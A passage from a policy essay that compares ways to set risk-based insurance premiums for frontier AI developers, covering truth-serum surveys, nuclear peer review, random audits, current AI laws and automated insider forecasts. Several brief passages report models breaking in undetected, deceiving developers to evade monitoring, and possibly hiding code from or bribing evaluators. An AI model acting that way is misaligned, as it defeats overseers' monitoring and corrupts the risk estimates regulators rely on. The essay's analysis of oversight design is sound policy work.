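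Two other results are relevant to Trout's scheme. Payment did not improve people's reports about themselves, which is a reason to doubt that it would improve developers' reports of their own risk. Letting neighbours see each other's rankings doubled accuracy when nothing depended on the rankings, but had no significant effect when grants depended on them.

An industry of five developers would differ from these groups in at least two ways. Participants visited each other about 22 times a month, and Hussam and colleagues found that 87% could correctly say which other members of their group owned a motorcycle. But AI developers hide their most important work from each other. The study also measured favouritism towards friends and family, whereas the main danger among developers is hostility towards competitors.

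The stakes were also much smaller. The top-ranked person got only one extra ticket per question, though participants did not know this. In a group of five with one grant, the ticket raised that person's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points, worth roughly 48 rupees. The serum paid about 25 rupees per question on average, so the reward was comparable to the stake. Participants also had no time to learn how to exploit the payment rule, whereas developers could learn this over several annual surveys.

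### Nuclear peer review and shared reputation

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. It inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice, and Trout reports that commentators have found it very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

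Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a condition of cover. This requirement gives utilities a strong reason to submit to inspection. Other people can check what an inspector finds at a plant, and the system doesn't require competitors to estimate each other's chance of disaster as a number.

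Trout attributes the success of self-regulation in nuclear power partly to peer pressure and the constant threat of government action. Self-regulation also worked because public trust was fragile, so one company's accident could damage them all. AI developers face a similar risk. An AI version of Three Mile Island would harm the whole industry's reputation. Trout describes this as a collective action problem because everyone would benefit from preventing such an accident, but each company has too little reason to act alone.

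This gives developers a reason to report real dangers at a rival, but it may be a weak one. Suppose an accident at a rival would cost a developer $10 billion, and an honest warning would lead the rival to cut the risk of that accident from 1% to 0.5%. The warning is then worth $50 million to the developer, a tenth of what it saves each year under mutual leniency. The two would be equal only if the accident cost the developer $100 billion, five times what a $20 billion company has to lose.

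Shared reputation does even less to prevent exaggeration. A developer that fears an accident at a rival might be glad to see the rival overcharged if that made the rival more careful. It would hesitate to exaggerate in public, because an alarming estimate of one company's risk could make customers and regulators wary of the others. But the same fear would discourage it from publishing a true warning.

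Nuclear operators also had less reason than AI developers to harm each other. When they founded INPO, most US electric utilities were regional monopolies, so one company gained little if another had to pay more. They could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival examine an unreleased model.

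A mutual insurer could bring developers' interests closer together. Trout wants policymakers to encourage the creation of a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. If five members shared losses equally and could afford to pay, each would bear $20 billion of a $100 billion loss. An extra percentage point of annual risk at one member would then cost each of the others an average of $200 million a year, so they would want to know about it. But if the mutual needed to raise a fixed total in premiums, a member could lower its own share by exaggerating a competitor's risk. An impartial rule like de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman's could prevent that with four or more members, although each member would still gain if its competitors paid more.

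## Self-reports checked by random audits

A government could also let each developer report on itself, audit some of the reports at random and punish the false ones, as tax authorities do. A developer's payment would then no longer depend on what its competitors or outside experts say.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose a false report saves a developer S in premium. The state audits it with probability a, and an audit exposes the lie with probability d, so the chance of exposure is ad. An exposed developer pays the premium it should have paid, plus a fine F. Lying doesn't pay if

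adF ≥ (1 − ad)S

so the fine must be at least

S × (1 − ad)/ad

If the saving is $500 million, the audit rate is 10% and audits detect half of all lies, the chance of exposure is 5%. The fine must then be 19 times the saving, or $9.5 billion.

| Audit rate | Lies an audit detects | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $9.5 billion |
| 10% | 90% | $5.1 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $1.5 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $500 million |
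| 100% | 90% | $56 million |

A developer worth $20 billion could just about pay a fine of $9.5 billion. But in the rare-danger example, hiding a warning sign saved about $7.3 billion, so the fine would have to be almost $140 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Tax authorities audit at random because they have millions of taxpayers. With only five or so developers, the state could audit all of them every year, which would reduce the necessary fine to $7.3 billion. Random selection would still help auditors choose which records to read.

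Full access doesn't guarantee detection. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of the four break-ins by its models. A company in that position would file a false report in good faith, and a court might hesitate to fine it billions of dollars for an oversight. That is another reason to prefer frequent audits and smaller fines.

### Whom to audit and how to treat a confession

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one party can learn the other's circumstances only by paying for an inspection. If inspections can't be random, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. The equivalent here would be to charge every developer the highest premium unless it asks for a lower one and submits to an audit.

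Townsend also showed that random inspections can be cheaper. In 1987 Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out how best to audit people whose wealth is unknown. The less wealth someone reports, the more likely the audit should be, and people who prove honest when audited should get some money back. For developers, this means auditing the lowest risk estimates most often. Suppose the highest plausible risk is 7.5%, audits detect half of all lies and the fine can't exceed $10 billion. A developer that reports 0.2% might be saving $7.3 billion by lying, so the state must audit such reports at least 84% of the time. One that reports 7% can be saving at most $500 million, so an audit rate of about 10% is enough.

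Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that the state can also benefit from lowering penalties for offenders who confess. If an offender who stays silent faces an expected penalty of $500 million, the state can charge slightly less to anyone who confesses. Offenders will then confess, deterrence hardly changes, and the state has fewer people to investigate. Under an audit scheme, a developer that discovers a mistake in last year's report should therefore pay less for admitting it than it would expect to pay for hiding it.

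That argument assumes that offenders know what they have done. A developer that had to pay for whatever it found might search its records less carefully. The state would therefore have to specify which searches developers must do and audit whether they had done them.

Experts surveyed by Romanosky and colleagues ranked voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising measures, and mandatory audits among the least promising. The theory suggests combining audits with disclosure incentives, because a reduced penalty for confessing gives a developer little reason to confess if it doesn't expect an audit.

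### What current laws require and punish

The fines in current AI laws are far smaller than the formula requires. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU AI Act's limit depends on the company's turnover. The last column of the table assumes a 10% audit rate and audits that detect half of all lies.

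| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Largest saving the fine could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | $1 million | $53,000 |
| New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | $53,000, then $158,000 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | $53,000, then $158,000 |
| EU | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $16 million, for a turnover of $10 billion |

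Only a company with a turnover of about $317 billion could face an EU fine of $9.5 billion. Legislators in California and New York considered larger fines and then cut them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original limits as $10 million and $30 million, and a California Assembly committee analysis records a cut from $10 million. Even $10 million is about a thousandth of the fine the example requires.

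The comparison is a little unfair, because none of these laws charges a premium that a developer could reduce by lying. Exposure could also cost a company's owners more than the fine. They would lose $2 billion if it cut the value of a $20 billion company by 10%. But a government that added a premium based on risk to these laws would need much larger penalties.

It would also need to require developers to report more. The three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from using their models internally. None of the three laws requires developers to report a probability.

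The states' definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's January break-in and the eleven-month gap in its safety filter would probably not have qualified, but a premium would have to take account of both.

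The EU comes closest to asking for a probability. Article 55 of its AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Developers who follow the accompanying code of practice must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show that it complies with the law in some other way. The European Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing access to a model.

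### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Before Illinois passed its law, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers were following their own frameworks. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law left them out (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

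From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe or judge whether the developer's estimate is reasonable, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and sends the redacted version to the state. The developer keeps the full version, so a state agency setting a premium might never see the most important passages.

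The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But an auditor that wants the work again next year still has a reason to please its client.

### The trial in Gujarat

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest, because industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to 3ie's summary, the experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of which moved to the new system.

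The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

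This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Illinois has not adopted any of these measures.

Gujarat's audit reforms would be harder to introduce for AI. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Engineers can also check a reading of chimney smoke by measuring it again. A second auditor could rerun an AI safety test, but couldn't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

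### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have better access than Illinois guarantees. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared these staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which evaluate or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

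People who work inside a company for months are more likely to notice a missing test than annual visitors, and they can ask staff about it. But both arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators can't impose fines. The redactions can also remove the most useful evidence, as they did from METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. If their findings were used to set a premium, the evaluators would need to be able to show the agency the unredacted evidence, even if nobody else saw it.

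### What an audit can't show

Even a perfect auditor can check only facts. If a developer's tests found a warning sign and the developer reported that they hadn't, the auditor can use the test records to prove the report false. If the developer reports the sign but puts the risk at 0.2% when it privately estimates 7.5%, the stated figure is an opinion, and the auditor can prove it insincere only by finding evidence that the developer held a different one, such as a second forecast prepared for the board.

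The fine needed to deter a lie depends heavily on how likely an audit is to expose it. Suppose the state audits every report and a lie saves the developer $500 million. If an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a hidden test result, the fine for hiding one must be $500 million. If it has only a 1% chance of exposing an insincere probability, the fine for reporting one must be $49.5 billion.

The law also protects opinions. All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Where well-informed people could defend any estimate from 0.05% to 5%, a developer can report the lowest, much as banks chose favourable risk models.

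An agency can avoid much of this problem by asking the developer for facts and using them to update its own prior estimate of the risk. The developer's opinion then matters only when nobody is sure what the facts mean.

### A company that writes nothing down

A careful company could avoid leaving any record of a second forecast. Suppose its executives discuss the test results in person, agree that the risk is about 7.5%, write down nothing about this and report 0.2%. They disclose the test results but argue that the warning sign means very little.

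Current laws let a developer avoid making a numerical estimate of its risk. The requirement to summarise "any assessment" of internal risk applies only to assessments that exist. A developer must have a framework that explains how it assesses risk, but the framework can call for a verbal rating such as "low". An Illinois auditor would find that a developer that gave only this rating had followed its framework.

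The state could require a signed and dated estimate, with reasons, before each training run. An auditor can easily prove that the document is missing, but executives could write 0.2% whatever they believe. It would help more to make them state before the tests what each possible result would mean, because they could not then dismiss a warning sign without contradicting themselves.

Auditors could also interview staff separately. Executives who misreported would then have to trust everyone at the meeting to tell the same lie, including people who have since left the company. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees who work on serious safety incidents and report a substantial danger, but neither state's law pays them for reporting it.

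A company's behaviour may also reveal what it believes, as the interest rates on German banks' loans did. An auditor might ask why a developer that reports a 0.2% risk has paid a high price for private insurance against the same danger. The explanation could be innocent, such as unusually cautious directors, so the purchase would be a reason to investigate, not proof that the developer lied.

A company could even skip the tests and then truthfully report that it had seen no warning signs. An audit can expose this only if the state has already decided which tests every developer must run, and that list will tend to lag behind the technology.

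### Forecasts from a company's own records

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes estimating risk without asking developers for their own estimates. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on leading AI models and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would separately forecast the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned.

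One of Abaluck's examples is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger safeguards. For the incident to count, GPT-7 must be either a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor, so OpenAI couldn't escape responsibility by pointing to a rival's model.

Abaluck, an economist, wants high forecasts to trigger a pause in development, which would end once the forecasts had fallen for long enough. An agency could also multiply the same probabilities by the expected losses to set a premium. Executives who wrote nothing down would lose much of their advantage, because the evaluators would draw their own conclusions from the test results. If the agency used the same evaluators for every company, two companies with the same evidence would get the same estimate.

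The evaluators would have to show that they can forecast what Abaluck calls validation events, which happen often enough to check. These include release dates, the scores of unreleased models on future tests, security incidents that fall short of a disaster, and how much one model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52-fold, compared with 4-fold for a skilled human. An evaluator could forecast the next model's result. Abaluck would use the evaluators only if they forecast better than people and markets that lacked inside information.

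In Abaluck's analysis of forecasting records, the best models of 2025–26 were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. Those models had no inside information, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Abaluck would supplement model forecasts with less frequent human ones until models match superforecasters.

An evaluator pays no premium, so unlike a developer it has no financial reason to be accurate about validation events and misleading about catastrophe. But its skill at forecasting validation events may not extend to much rarer events. If an evaluator gives 100 events a 10% chance and about 10 happen, we can trust its 10% forecasts but have learned little about its 0.01% forecasts.

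The scheme also makes it more profitable to hide records. Abaluck suggests checking regularly that the records are complete and penalizing deliberate concealment, including with large fines, criminal charges and loss of permission to train or release models. The threat of prison could deter executives even when their company couldn't pay the fine. But people could still keep their worries out of the research notes. Abaluck also suggests that companies give employees money to trade in internal prediction markets, which would put some of those worries on record. Employees would know, however, that a pessimistic trade might shut down their own project.

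A developer's AI model might also conceal code from the evaluators, or offer them something in return for a misleading forecast. To make such deals harder, Abaluck would use evaluators from several sources, keep their identities secret from developers and set alarms to go off if any communication is detected. Abaluck admits that completely preventing models from hiding code is probably impossible, and wants the evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts, which would require them to estimate how much they hadn't seen.

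### Audits compared with the truth serum

Trout's argument that the truth serum protects secrets better than inspections holds when the other respondents are outsiders. But outsiders' answers do little to expose a false report, and peers who could expose one would need the same access as an auditor. Safeguards can also limit the damage an auditor could do. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their premises, and Abaluck's evaluators would run on secure computers with no outside connection and release only their forecasts and a sealed explanation for the regulator.

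Trout also expects the serum to be cheaper than audits. Stationing 20 auditors at each of five developers, at $500,000 a year per auditor, would cost the state $50 million a year. In the coin-toss example, serum payments to the same five developers could total about $1.7 billion after a single survey. The serum becomes cheap only with a leave-one-out fee, which doesn't account for information that only one developer has.

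An agreement among developers does much less damage to an audit. Five companies that all hide a warning sign are each as likely to be caught as one that hides it alone, and once auditors caught the first, they would know what to look for at the others. Collusion between a company and its auditor is the greater danger. An auditor with only five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market if one left. The state could reduce this danger by paying auditors itself and checking their work, as in Gujarat.

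The serum would have penalised the engineer who discovered a broken monitor for giving an honest estimate, whereas an auditor who tested the monitor would find the fault whatever the engineer said. But auditors can't check the probability that a missed attempt by a misaligned model leads to a $100 billion loss, because no test or log contains it. The serum can pay independent experts to say what they believe that probability is, although it can't show whether they are right.
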